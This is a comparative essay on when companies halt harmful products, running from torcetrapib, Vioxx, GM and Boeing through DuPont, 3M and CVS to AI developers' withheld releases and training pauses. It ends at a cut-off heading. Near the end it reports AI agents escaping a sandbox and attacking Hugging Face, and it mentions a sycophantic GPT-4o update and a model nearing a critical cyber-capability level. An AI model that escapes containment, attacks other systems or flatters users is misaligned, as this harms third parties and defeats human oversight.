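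Other companies' projects show a similar pattern. Waring and colleagues (2015) pooled data on 812 drug candidates from AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer. Toxic effects in laboratory and animal tests accounted for 40 percent of the terminations, and safety problems in people for another 11 percent. Harrison (2016) looked only at failures in Phase II and III trials between 2013 and 2015, and attributed 24 percent of those with a known cause to safety.

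These percentages are shares of closures. Calculating how often companies stop after a warning also requires the number of projects that continued after a worrying result, which none of the three studies reports.

Even so, drug companies stop far more readily before sale than after it. A company that closes a project early saves the cost of later trials, which can run to hundreds of millions of dollars. It has no customers to disappoint and no past sales to defend in court. It also knows that the FDA is unlikely to approve a drug with a serious unexplained danger, so carrying on would often gain it nothing. Car makers in the United States do not need NHTSA's approval before they sell a new model, so they have one less reason to stop early.

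### Monitoring boards and the end of torcetrapib

In a large drug trial, the doctors and the company usually do not know which patients are receiving the drug. A data and safety monitoring board, made up of outside doctors and statisticians who do know, compares the groups at intervals and can recommend that the company end the trial.

The board needs a rule for deciding when a difference is large enough to stop the trial, because repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the board would stop for any difference that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time. The risk of stopping by mistake is 5 percent with one check and about 14 percent with five evenly spaced checks. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, is to require very strong evidence at the first check and less at each later one. With five checks, the first requires a difference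 that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, and the last requires one that chance would produce about 4 percent of the time. Boards often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because they do not need proof that a drug kills patients before they stop giving it.

Pfizer's torcetrapib shows how such a rule can stop a valuable project. The drug raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and Pfizer hoped it would succeed Lipitor, then the world's best-selling medicine. The company had spent about $800 million on it and enrolled about 15,000 patients in its main trial. Half took torcetrapib with Lipitor, and the rest took Lipitor alone.

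On 2 December 2006, the board monitoring the trial told Pfizer that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the group not taking it. If the drug made no difference, a split at least that uneven between two equal groups would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The difference had crossed a limit set before the trial began. Pfizer ended the trial and the whole project that day. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, had praised the drug to investors. The company lost about $21 billion in market value when the stock market reopened.

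Pfizer was legally free to reject the board's recommendation, but it had little to gain by doing so. The FDA could have stopped the trial, and every later death would have invited a lawsuit, so the halt is better coded as "threatened" than as unforced. Pfizer deserves more credit for agreeing to the rule in advance, when it still expected the drug to succeed. But earlier trials had shown that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, and the company had gone ahead with the large trial hoping the benefits would outweigh this risk.

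### Merck and Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach, in 1999. That year, it was testing Vioxx against naproxen, an older drug, in a trial of about 8,000 patients. By November, 79 patients on Vioxx and 41 on naproxen had died or suffered serious heart problems. The trial's monitoring board saw these figures and let the trial continue. Having a monitoring board therefore doesn't guarantee that a trial will stop over a safety concern, especially when the trial was designed to study something else, in this case stomach bleeding.

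The final results, in 2000, showed 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen, though the first published article included only 17 of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. This was possible because naproxen affects clotting somewhat like aspirin does, but it would have had to be remarkably protective to explain a fivefold difference. Merck did not run a trial designed mainly to settle the question. It kept promoting the drug, and in 2002 the FDA added information about the heart risk to the label.

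In a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, 46 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on a placebo. Because the comparison group took a placebo, Merck could no longer attribute the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, as it had in an earlier trial. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, and about a week later, on 30 September 2004, Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. Vioxx sales had been $2.5 billion the year before, about 11 percent of the company's total. Merck's shares fell 27 percent in a day.

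The FDA had not demanded the withdrawal, and in February 2005 its advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. Merck therefore gave up a major product it might have been able to keep selling with a stronger warning. But continued sales after the placebo trial would have been very hard to defend in court, and Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over sales before the withdrawal. "Threatened" is again the better code, though the case for "unforced" is stronger than for torcetrapib.

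Merck withdrew the drug four years after the 2000 results, close to the median of three years that Onakpoya and colleagues found for newer drugs. The 2004 decision looks responsible on its own, but slow given the 2000 results.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

In 2002 an engineer at General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could turn it out of the "run" position. The engine would then stall, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

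GM knew by 2005 that some of its cars were stalling on the road. Its engineers considered several repairs, including one that would have cost less than a dollar a car, but the company rejected them because of cost. It classed the stalls as an inconvenience to customers. This classification mattered because a car maker's legal duty to report begins only when it decides it has a safety defect. In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which made it much harder for later investigators to see why older cars were more dangerous.

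GM began the recall in February 2014, after lawyers for the family of a woman who died in one of the cars discovered that the part had been changed. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, and GM paid $935 million in federal penalties.

NHTSA considered opening an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times. A list of investigations would have missed the defect for as long as GM was concealing it. The scandal also seems to have changed how other companies behaved. According to NHTSA, uninfluenced recalls rose from 530 in 2013 to 714 in 2014, while influenced recalls fell from 181 to 155. GM's own recalls account for part of the rise, but the change still suggests that many "uninfluenced" recalls were responses to a more threatening regulator, even though it had not investigated those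 particular defects.

### Boeing between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

Boeing reminded airlines of an existing emergency procedure and began to rewrite the software. It had some reason to think this was enough, because a crew on the same aircraft had survived the same fault the day before. But in December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Neither the FAA nor Boeing grounded the planes, and both relied on pilots to respond correctly until the new software was ready.

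On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for a similar reason and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and Europe followed. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Donald Trump to argue that the plane was safe. The halt was not voluntary, because the FAA ordered it on 13 March, although Boeing then announced that it supported the decision. American airlines could not carry passengers on the plane for 20 months, though Boeing kept building it until January 2020. The grounding cost the company more than $20 billion.

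### What the statistics leave out

| Question | Torcetrapib | Vioxx | GM ignition switch | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Pfizer, on a board's advice | Merck, after a board stopped a trial | GM | Regulators |
| How free was the decision? | Threatened | Threatened | Threatened | Ordered |
| Had harm occurred? | Yes, in a trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did stopping cost? | An $800 million project and its expected sales | $2.5 billion a year in sales | Repairs to 2.6 million cars | Over $20 billion |
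| Could rivals continue? | Yes, with similar drugs | Yes, Pfizer kept selling Celebrex | Yes | Yes |
| Was the halt full or partial? | Full | Full | Partial | Partial, because production continued |
| How long did it last? | Permanent | Permanent | Until each car's repair | 20 months in the United States |
| What ended it? | Nothing | Nothing | A new switch | New software and pilot training |

Each company had at least one earlier chance to stop. Pfizer knew about the blood pressure results before its large trial, Merck had the naproxen comparison in 2000, GM discussed repairs in 2005, and Boeing could have stopped after the Lion Air crash. Databases of recalls and withdrawals include GM's 2014 recall and Merck's 2004 withdrawal, but not either company's earlier decision not to stop.

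If we also count one earlier refusal to halt by each company, companies halted three times in eight opportunities, or 38 percent. These cases are famous because people died, so they can't tell us how often companies ordinarily halt.

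## When have companies given up a profitable product before being forced to?

Companies have occasionally ended a lawful, profitable business because it harmed other people, but that business was usually a small part of their sales. CFCs made up about 2 percent of sales at the chemical company DuPont when it gave them up. 3M gave up two lines of persistent chemicals that made up about 2 and 4 percent of its sales, and the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco, which made up 1.6 percent. The companies that depended on cigarettes, leaded petrol or asbestos kept selling them for decades after they had evidence of harm.

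### DuPont and CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile history of the company, DuPont promised to stop making the compounds if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. But DuPont kept the right to decide which evidence was reputable.

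Some of DuPont's customers acted before it did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other consumer companies followed, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. American CFC makers then had excess capacity, and their prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade.

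When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organise producers and users to lobby against them. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) reports that DuPont nearly stopped its research on substitutes soon after Ronald Reagan's election because it no longer expected further regulation. Its representatives also told scientists that the CFC market had stopped growing, when output was rising by about 7 percent a year. DuPont officials insist they did not know about this growth until 1986.

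British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont said it would be "prudent to limit" CFC emissions worldwide, though it still saw no immediate hazard. Its scientists had calculated that continued growth in emissions would deplete the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested. They also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

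DuPont had a commercial reason too. Substitutes cost more to make, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were cheap and plentiful. An international cap would make CFCs scarce, and DuPont could then sell substitutes at a projected five to ten times the price. Refrigerator makers could bear the increase because the coolant was a small part of their costs. Few rivals could afford the research and the new plants. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont could use regulation to turn a marginal business into a better one.

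On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Eleven days later an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. In the oral history *Richard E. Heckert* (Heckert and Bohning, 1994), Heckert says the company decided three days after receiving the definitive study. The decision was fast, but it came nearly thirteen years after DuPont's promise.

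DuPont had an estimated $675 million a year in CFC sales at stake, or about 2 percent of its $30 billion in total sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the world market at $2.7 billion a year, and its *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* put DuPont's share at about a quarter. DuPont expected to replace much of the lost sales. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that DuPont's CFC profits rose by 50 percent in 1987, and that the EPA expected the treaty and the resulting shortages to bring the five American producers about $7 billion.

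Still, DuPont took a risk. Substitute refrigerants were at least five years away, and a promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that the company committed more than $75 million to research on alternatives in 1988 and 1989. Some of its customers in electronics then switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, which removed the most profitable part of the remaining business.

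DuPont's exit from CFCs was "threatened", and about half of it was close to "ordered". Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which would halve CFC use by 1999, and the EPA had already proposed matching rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. DuPont volunteered to give up only the other half, and at first it gave no timetable. It knew that the new findings would probably lead governments to tighten the treaty. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may be true, but the company had already worked them out two years earlier.

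DuPont's exit lasted, although the company kept arguing about its speed. The Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings about regulation, cites DuPont's testimony in January 1990 that ending CFC production by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". Less than two years later DuPont chose 1996 as its own deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). In a 1992 advertisement, its promise to end sales covered only the United States and other developed countries. Two other American producers, Allied-Signal and Pennwalt, also said they would leave the business, and the treaty eventually closed it to everyone else.

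### 3M's two exits

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down in nature. One of them, PFOS, came from the chemistry used to make 3M's Scotchgard stain repellents and some firefighting foams. 3M (2000) announced on 16 May 2000 that it would stop making these products, which brought in about 2 percent of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales. It expected a one-time charge of about $200 million. Its shares rose by more than $4 that day to just over $90, according to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*.

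3M maintained that its products were safe and attributed its decision to phase out PFOS to responsible environmental management. The EPA described more pressure in an email to foreign officials that day, *Phaseout of PFOS* (Auer, 2000), which said the decision followed "negotiations with EPA". Tests had found PFOS in the blood of people who had never worked with it, and the agency estimated that the body takes about four years to remove half of it. In a rat study, many second-generation offspring died at doses their parents survived.

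Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, argues that the EPA had little power to force 3M to withdraw PFOS. The chemical was already on the market when the main American chemicals law took effect, so the agency would have had to prove an unreasonable risk and weigh the available substitutes. It had spent nearly ten years and compiled a 45,000-page record to ban asbestos, and a court still struck down the ban. Auer likewise wrote in an email that regulation would have been "difficult and time consuming at best". Higgins concludes that 3M acted mainly out of environmental responsibility and concern for its image, and that fear of lawsuits played at most a minor part.

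Evidence that emerged later weakens this conclusion. In 1975, two university scientists told 3M they had found a compound resembling its chemicals in the blood of the general public. In 2006, the company paid a penalty of more than $1.5 million to settle 244 alleged violations of chemical reporting rules. Higgins also thought it unlikely that PFOS would ever count as a hazardous substance under the law on cleaning up polluted sites, but the EPA classified it as one in 2024. The people at 3M who knew most about PFOS had more reason to fear lawsuits than an outsider could see in 2003. Since a regulator was also pressing for the halt, "threatened" is the better code.

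Related chemicals stayed in production after 3M's exit. The company reformulated Scotchgard with a related compound that leaves the body faster, and it stayed in the wider PFAS business for another 25 years. It had also supplied DuPont with PFOA, a similar chemical used to make Teflon, and DuPont built its own PFOA plant after 3M withdrew. The EPA fined DuPont $10.25 million in 2005 for failing to report the risks of PFOA, according to a timeline by the campaign group EWG. DuPont's conduct over CFCs was therefore a poor guide to how it would handle PFOA.

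3M (2022) announced in December 2022 that it would stop all PFAS production by the end of 2025. The chemicals brought in about $1.3 billion a year, just under 4 percent of the company's sales. At the stated margin of 16 percent, they earned about $200 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation. 3M expected the exit to cost between $1.3 billion and $2.3 billion.

In the announcement, 3M cited "accelerating regulatory trends", and this time it was clearly under pressure. Belgian authorities had halted much of the production at its plant near Antwerp in 2021, and thousands of lawsuits were pending in the United States. Six months after the announcement, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion. By leaving the business, 3M gave up a modest profit and stopped adding to the claims against it, though it still faced those over past pollution.

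3M stopped making PFAS on schedule. *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (Minnesota Star Tribune, 2026) reports that the exit eliminated 1,200 jobs and affected more than 22,000 items that the company made or used. PFAS still brought in $226 million in the final quarter, so 3M did not wait for demand to disappear. It still uses other companies' PFAS in some products, including parts such as seals and circuit boards for which alternatives are hard to find.

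### CVS and tobacco

In February 2014 CVS, the second-largest American drugstore chain, said it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores by October. *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales* (Felberbaum, 2014) reported that the decision would cost about $2 billion a year in sales, which PBS gives as 1.6 percent of revenue. The loss of about 17 cents a share was closer to 4 percent of the earnings CVS had forecast for the year, so the percentage of revenue can understate what a company gives up.

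CVS had less reason to fear regulators than DuPont or 3M did. Medical associations had long objected to tobacco sales in pharmacies, according to Chain Store Age, and San Francisco, Boston and some smaller places had banned them. But no national ban was near, so CVS's halt is best coded as "unforced".

Giving up tobacco also suited CVS's plans. The company managed prescription benefits for employers and insurers and wanted to work more closely with doctors and hospitals, which might hesitate to partner with a cigarette seller. It ended tobacco sales in September, a month early, and renamed itself CVS Health the same day (Sheikh, 2014, *CVS quits tobacco and shifts focus to health care*). Revenue for 2014 rose 9.9 percent to $139.4 billion, according to Sustainable Brands' *CVS Health Hits Record Sales After Knocking Out Tobacco*. Most of that growth came from managing prescriptions and would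 probably have happened anyway, so it does not show that giving up tobacco paid for itself.

CVS has not gone back to selling tobacco. Smokers could still buy cigarettes elsewhere, including at Walgreens, the largest chain, which kept selling them. But the exit seems to have had some effect, since CVS's own researchers reported in 2017 that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely than others to stop buying them.

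### Promises by technology companies

Technology companies have given up uses of their products more often than the products themselves, and most of these decisions cost them very little.

In June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, three companies restricted their facial recognition products within four days of each other. IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its system, Rekognition. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it.

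Researchers had shown two years earlier that facial recognition systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, so the companies already had a credible reason to stop. But they had little revenue to lose. Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to American police departments. One of Amazon's best-known police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had been paying about $7 a month. Specialist companies such as Clearview AI, for which police were a main market, kept selling to them.

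The companies have partly kept their promises. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021 and has not announced an end to it. In January 2024 a government inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition, and Amazon replied that its moratorium applied only to comparing faces in criminal investigations. Microsoft tightened its terms in 2024 to bar American police from using one of its AI services for facial recognition. IBM signed a contract with the British government in 2023 for a biometrics system that would let police and immigration officers match faces. IBM said this was not general-purpose software or mass surveillance. The contract may be consistent with the wording of IBM's 2020 letter, but not with how most readers understood it.

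Facebook made a larger change in November 2021, when it shut down the system that recognised people in users' photographs and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. More than a third of its daily users had switched the feature on, though Facebook did not charge for it. The company had recently paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law, so the halt counts as "threatened". It kept the option of using the technology again, and in October 2024, as Meta, it began testing facial recognition for two narrower purposes, catching advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and helping people recover their accounts.

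Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, halted a project before it had a product to sell. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, it announced on 2 June 2022 that it would develop a drone carrying a Taser. Its ethics board had recently voted against even a limited trial with police. Three days later Axon paused the project, and nine of the board's twelve members resigned. Axon isn't known to have sold an armed drone since. It later weakened a different commitment, however. In 2019 it followed the board's advice not to put face matching on body cameras, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face matching.

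In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, less than a hundredth of one percent of Google's annual revenue, and Palantir took on much of the work. Google won a place on a large military cloud contract in 2022, and in February 2025 it openly removed the weapons pledge, after six years and eight months. Two of its executives wrote of a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it.

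Character.AI, whose main service lets users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18 by 25 November and offer them a more structured way of making stories instead. The company said that fewer than 10 percent of its users reported being under 18, though some children probably gave a false age. Families had sued over the suicides of teenagers, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry, and the day before the announcement two senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Character.AI was acting under threat, but the restriction affected its core business more directly than any of the other technology companies' promises affected theirs. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters in January 2026, while general chatbots such as ChatGPT remained open to them.

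### Companies that carried on

In January 1954, weeks after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, American tobacco companies published a joint statement in hundreds of newspapers saying that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. That spring a Philip Morris executive promised that the company would stop business if it learned its product harmed customers. Internal papers later showed that these promises meant little. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was an addictive drug and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The companies made most of their profits from cigarettes and had no acceptable substitute that would have kept their customers. They fought in court for decades,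 agreed in 1998 to pay American states more than $200 billion, and still sell cigarettes.

In October 1924 five workers died after making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, owned by Standard Oil and General Motors, suspended sales while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. The committee studied 252 men for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, though it advised the government to keep studying the question. Ethyl resumed sales in 1926.

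A few months of study could show whether leaded petrol was poisoning garage workers, but not what decades of exhaust would do to children. The government left most of the later research to industry. When the EPA moved to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, Ethyl and other makers sued and lost. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

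DuPont also made the additive and could easily afford to stop, but it did not accept that the product did serious harm. Heckert said in 1994 that it was "not difficult for us to get out of the business", though he still doubted that removing lead from petrol had mattered as much to society as other problems.

Asbestos makers had some of the clearest internal evidence of harm. In 1949 a doctor at Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, found signs of lung disease on workers' X-rays and recommended not telling those who were not yet disabled. The company put its first warning labels on asbestos products in 1964. In August 1982, facing about 16,500 lawsuits, it filed for bankruptcy while still solvent by ordinary accounting. Lawsuits forced it out of asbestos before regulators did. As Higgins recounts, the EPA's ban came only in 1989 and soon failed in court.

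### Is it size or the threat of regulation?

One explanation is that companies give up a product when it supplies little of their revenue. The share was below 5 percent in every halt with a known or estimated figure. No company here voluntarily gave up the product that supplied most of its income. Character.AI came closest, but it restricted only one group of users.

But a small share of revenue is not enough to make a company give up a product. CFCs were also a minor business for DuPont in 1980, when it organised a lobby to protect them. 3M kept its other PFAS for a quarter of a century after giving up PFOS, and Walgreens kept selling tobacco. The pattern of companies giving up small products is also partly an artefact, because nearly all of the thousands of products DuPont and 3M sold were a small share of revenue. Most of their exits would have been small even if size had no influence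 on the decision.

The other explanation, that companies stop when regulation is near, fits DuPont in 1988 and 3M in 2022 very well, and it also fits Character.AI. It does not fit CVS, and it explains little about the halts by IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Axon and Google, which responded mainly to public anger, employees or advisers. Of these six unforced halts, only CVS's is known to have cost substantial revenue. The other five cost little enough that embarrassment was a sufficient reason to stop.

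Companies that depend on a product tend to fight regulation rather than give the product up. Ethyl and the asbestos industry sued the EPA, and tobacco companies resisted restrictions for decades. How much a company depends on a product therefore largely determines whether it can afford to give it up, while the threat of regulation or litigation often determines when it does. A substitute makes it easier to give up the product and to accept regulation, as it did for DuPont, because the company can then gain from rules that bind its rivals.

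The industrial exits also lasted longer than the technology companies' promises. DuPont and 3M closed or converted production, and later rules made a return difficult. In 2002, for example, the EPA restricted new uses of PFOS-type chemicals, after 3M had largely left the market (EPA). Google could drop its pledge by editing a web page because it had kept the staff, computers and models needed for the work.

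| Decision | Share of revenue given up | Substitute | How free? | Full or partial? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFCs, 1988 | About 2% | Other refrigerants, in development | Threatened | Full, in stages | Yes |
| 3M, PFOS, 2000 | About 2% | Related PFAS | Threatened | Partial, as other PFAS continued | Yes |
| 3M, all PFAS manufacture, 2022–25 | Just under 4% | Some PFAS-free products | Threatened, partly ordered in Belgium | Full for manufacture, partial for use | Yes, so far |
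| CVS, tobacco, 2014 | 1.6% | Health services | Unforced | Full | Yes |
| IBM, general facial recognition, 2020 | Very small | Other software | Unforced | Partial | In part: British contract in 2023 |
| Amazon, police facial recognition, 2020 | Very small | Other cloud services | Unforced | Partial | Yes, as Amazon defines it |
| Microsoft, police facial recognition, 2020 | None reported | Other cloud services | Unforced | Partial | Yes, as far as is known |
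| Facebook, face recognition, 2021 | No direct revenue | Manual tagging | Threatened | Partial | In part: narrower uses from 2024 |
| Axon, armed drones, 2022 | None yet | Unarmed drones, Tasers | Unforced | Full for the project | Yes, as far as is known |
| Google, AI for weapons, 2018 | Under 0.01% for the Maven contract | Other cloud contracts | Unforced | Partial | No: pledge removed in 2025 |
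| Character.AI, open-ended chat for minors, 2025 | Unknown; under 10% of users | Structured stories | Threatened | Partial | No known reversal |
| Tobacco companies, from 1954 | Most of it, had they stopped | None that customers would accept | Refusal | None | Still selling |
| Ethyl, leaded petrol, 1925 | Nearly all, while sales stopped | Other fuels and additives | Threatened | Full | No: resumed in 1926 |
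| Ethyl, leaded petrol, 1970s | A large part, had it stopped | Unleaded petrol | Refusal | None | Sales continued until bans |
| Johns-Manville, asbestos, 1949–82 | A large part, had it stopped | Fibreglass for some uses | Refusal | None | Sales continued until lawsuits led to bankruptcy |

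## What have AI developers halted or withheld so far?

AI developers have held back finished models since 2019, but leading companies did not announce pauses in training until the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused some training in late July and again in September. Anthropic paused some over the summer, and in November it postponed the start of its next model. Each halt covered only part of a company's work, and they were short. OpenAI's second pause lasted at most 11 days, and Anthropic expects its November delay to last at least six weeks.

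Withheld and withdrawn releases need to be kept apart from pauses in training, because only a pause can delay the next, more capable model.

### Withheld and withdrawn releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive material in bulk. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates had published their own replica, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI little because it did not yet sell language models. Its research continued without interruption, and in 2020 it announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

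Anthropic probably gave up more in 2022, when it delayed its first Claude model by about six months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and Anthropic released Claude the following March, so Anthropic may have lost the chance to bring out the first popular chatbot. Google withheld its image generator Imagen from the public in 2022, and in 2023 Meta withheld Voicebox, which can imitate a voice from a short recording. Both companies cited the risk of misuse, but their rivals offered similar tools.

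Companies have usually withdrawn models within days of launch, after the public found the problem. In November 2022 Meta took down its demo of Galactica, a model meant to help scientists write, after three days of complaints that it produced convincing falsehoods. In July 2025 xAI temporarily stopped its chatbot Grok from posting text replies on the social network X after Grok praised Hitler.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. It began restoring the previous version three days after it had finished releasing the new one. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update because other tests and early user feedback looked good. The company therefore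 went ahead despite a warning and halted only after launch. It gave up little by withdrawing the update because it had a working older version to offer.

When Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a more valuable product, in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic kept models of this class from the public partly because they were extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. Anthropic released a version to the public on 9 June. At first it quietly downgraded certain requests to the model, but it changed this practice after users objected.

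Anthropic had many paying customers by 2026, so withholding its best model from the public for two months was a commercial sacrifice. The halt was only partial, because the selected organisations had the model throughout and Anthropic was free to work on the next one.

### A call to pause and a promise to pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model, and in July Musk launched xAI, an AI company.

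OpenAI's response is harder to classify. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. For part of the six months, OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the letter asked. But Altman did not present this as a response to the letter, and OpenAI gave up nothing if it had not planned to start training then. It is fairest to count every laboratory that received the request as having refused it.

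Amodei still thinks they were right to refuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment risks to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about alignment research, but the letter also wanted time for shared safety rules and government oversight, which policymakers could have worked on without more capable models.

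In September 2023, Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training its models if they reached a certain level of capability, unless it could be certain that they would be safe. It dropped this pledge in February 2026 in favour of what Semafor described as more flexible responses. One Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The revised policy still provides for delay when Anthropic has a lead over its rivals, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk or until it no longer has the lead.

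The old trigger was probably too rigid, because nobody can be certain that a new model is safe. Even so, the revision is a warning about triggers in general, because the company that set this one removed it as competition increased, when keeping a promise to stop would have put the company at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic's training pauses all came after February 2026, so the original pledge cannot explain them.

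### OpenAI's first pause

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped their sandbox and were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut the agents down and then paused some training for two weeks from late July, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. It made the details public on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

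| Activity | What OpenAI did | Position on 18 August |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research, where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused immediately after the incident | Some work had resumed under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Paused for two weeks | The two weeks were over |
| The largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning | Put on hold | Still on hold |
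| Work on Astra, an unreleased model | Required the strictest security | Some continued, but a "significant number" of tasks were paused |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Continued | Continuing |
| Other research and products for customers | Continued | Continuing |

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety policy. Roughly, a model at this level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI stressed that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack.

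OpenAI had set this trigger in advance. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches Critical must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause, but it requires safeguards rather than a pause, and OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations. Still, OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, rather than waiting for proof.

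OpenAI may change or drop the trigger. It was already rewriting the framework when it described the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could be stricter or more lenient, but either way OpenAI will have changed its main safety rule soon after the rule first slowed its work.

The attack was probably the main cause of the first halt, while the finding about Astra added to what remained on hold in August. The two-week pause began in late July, before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, and by its own account OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the incident. However, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so it is difficult to say which event caused the pause.

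### How large was it?

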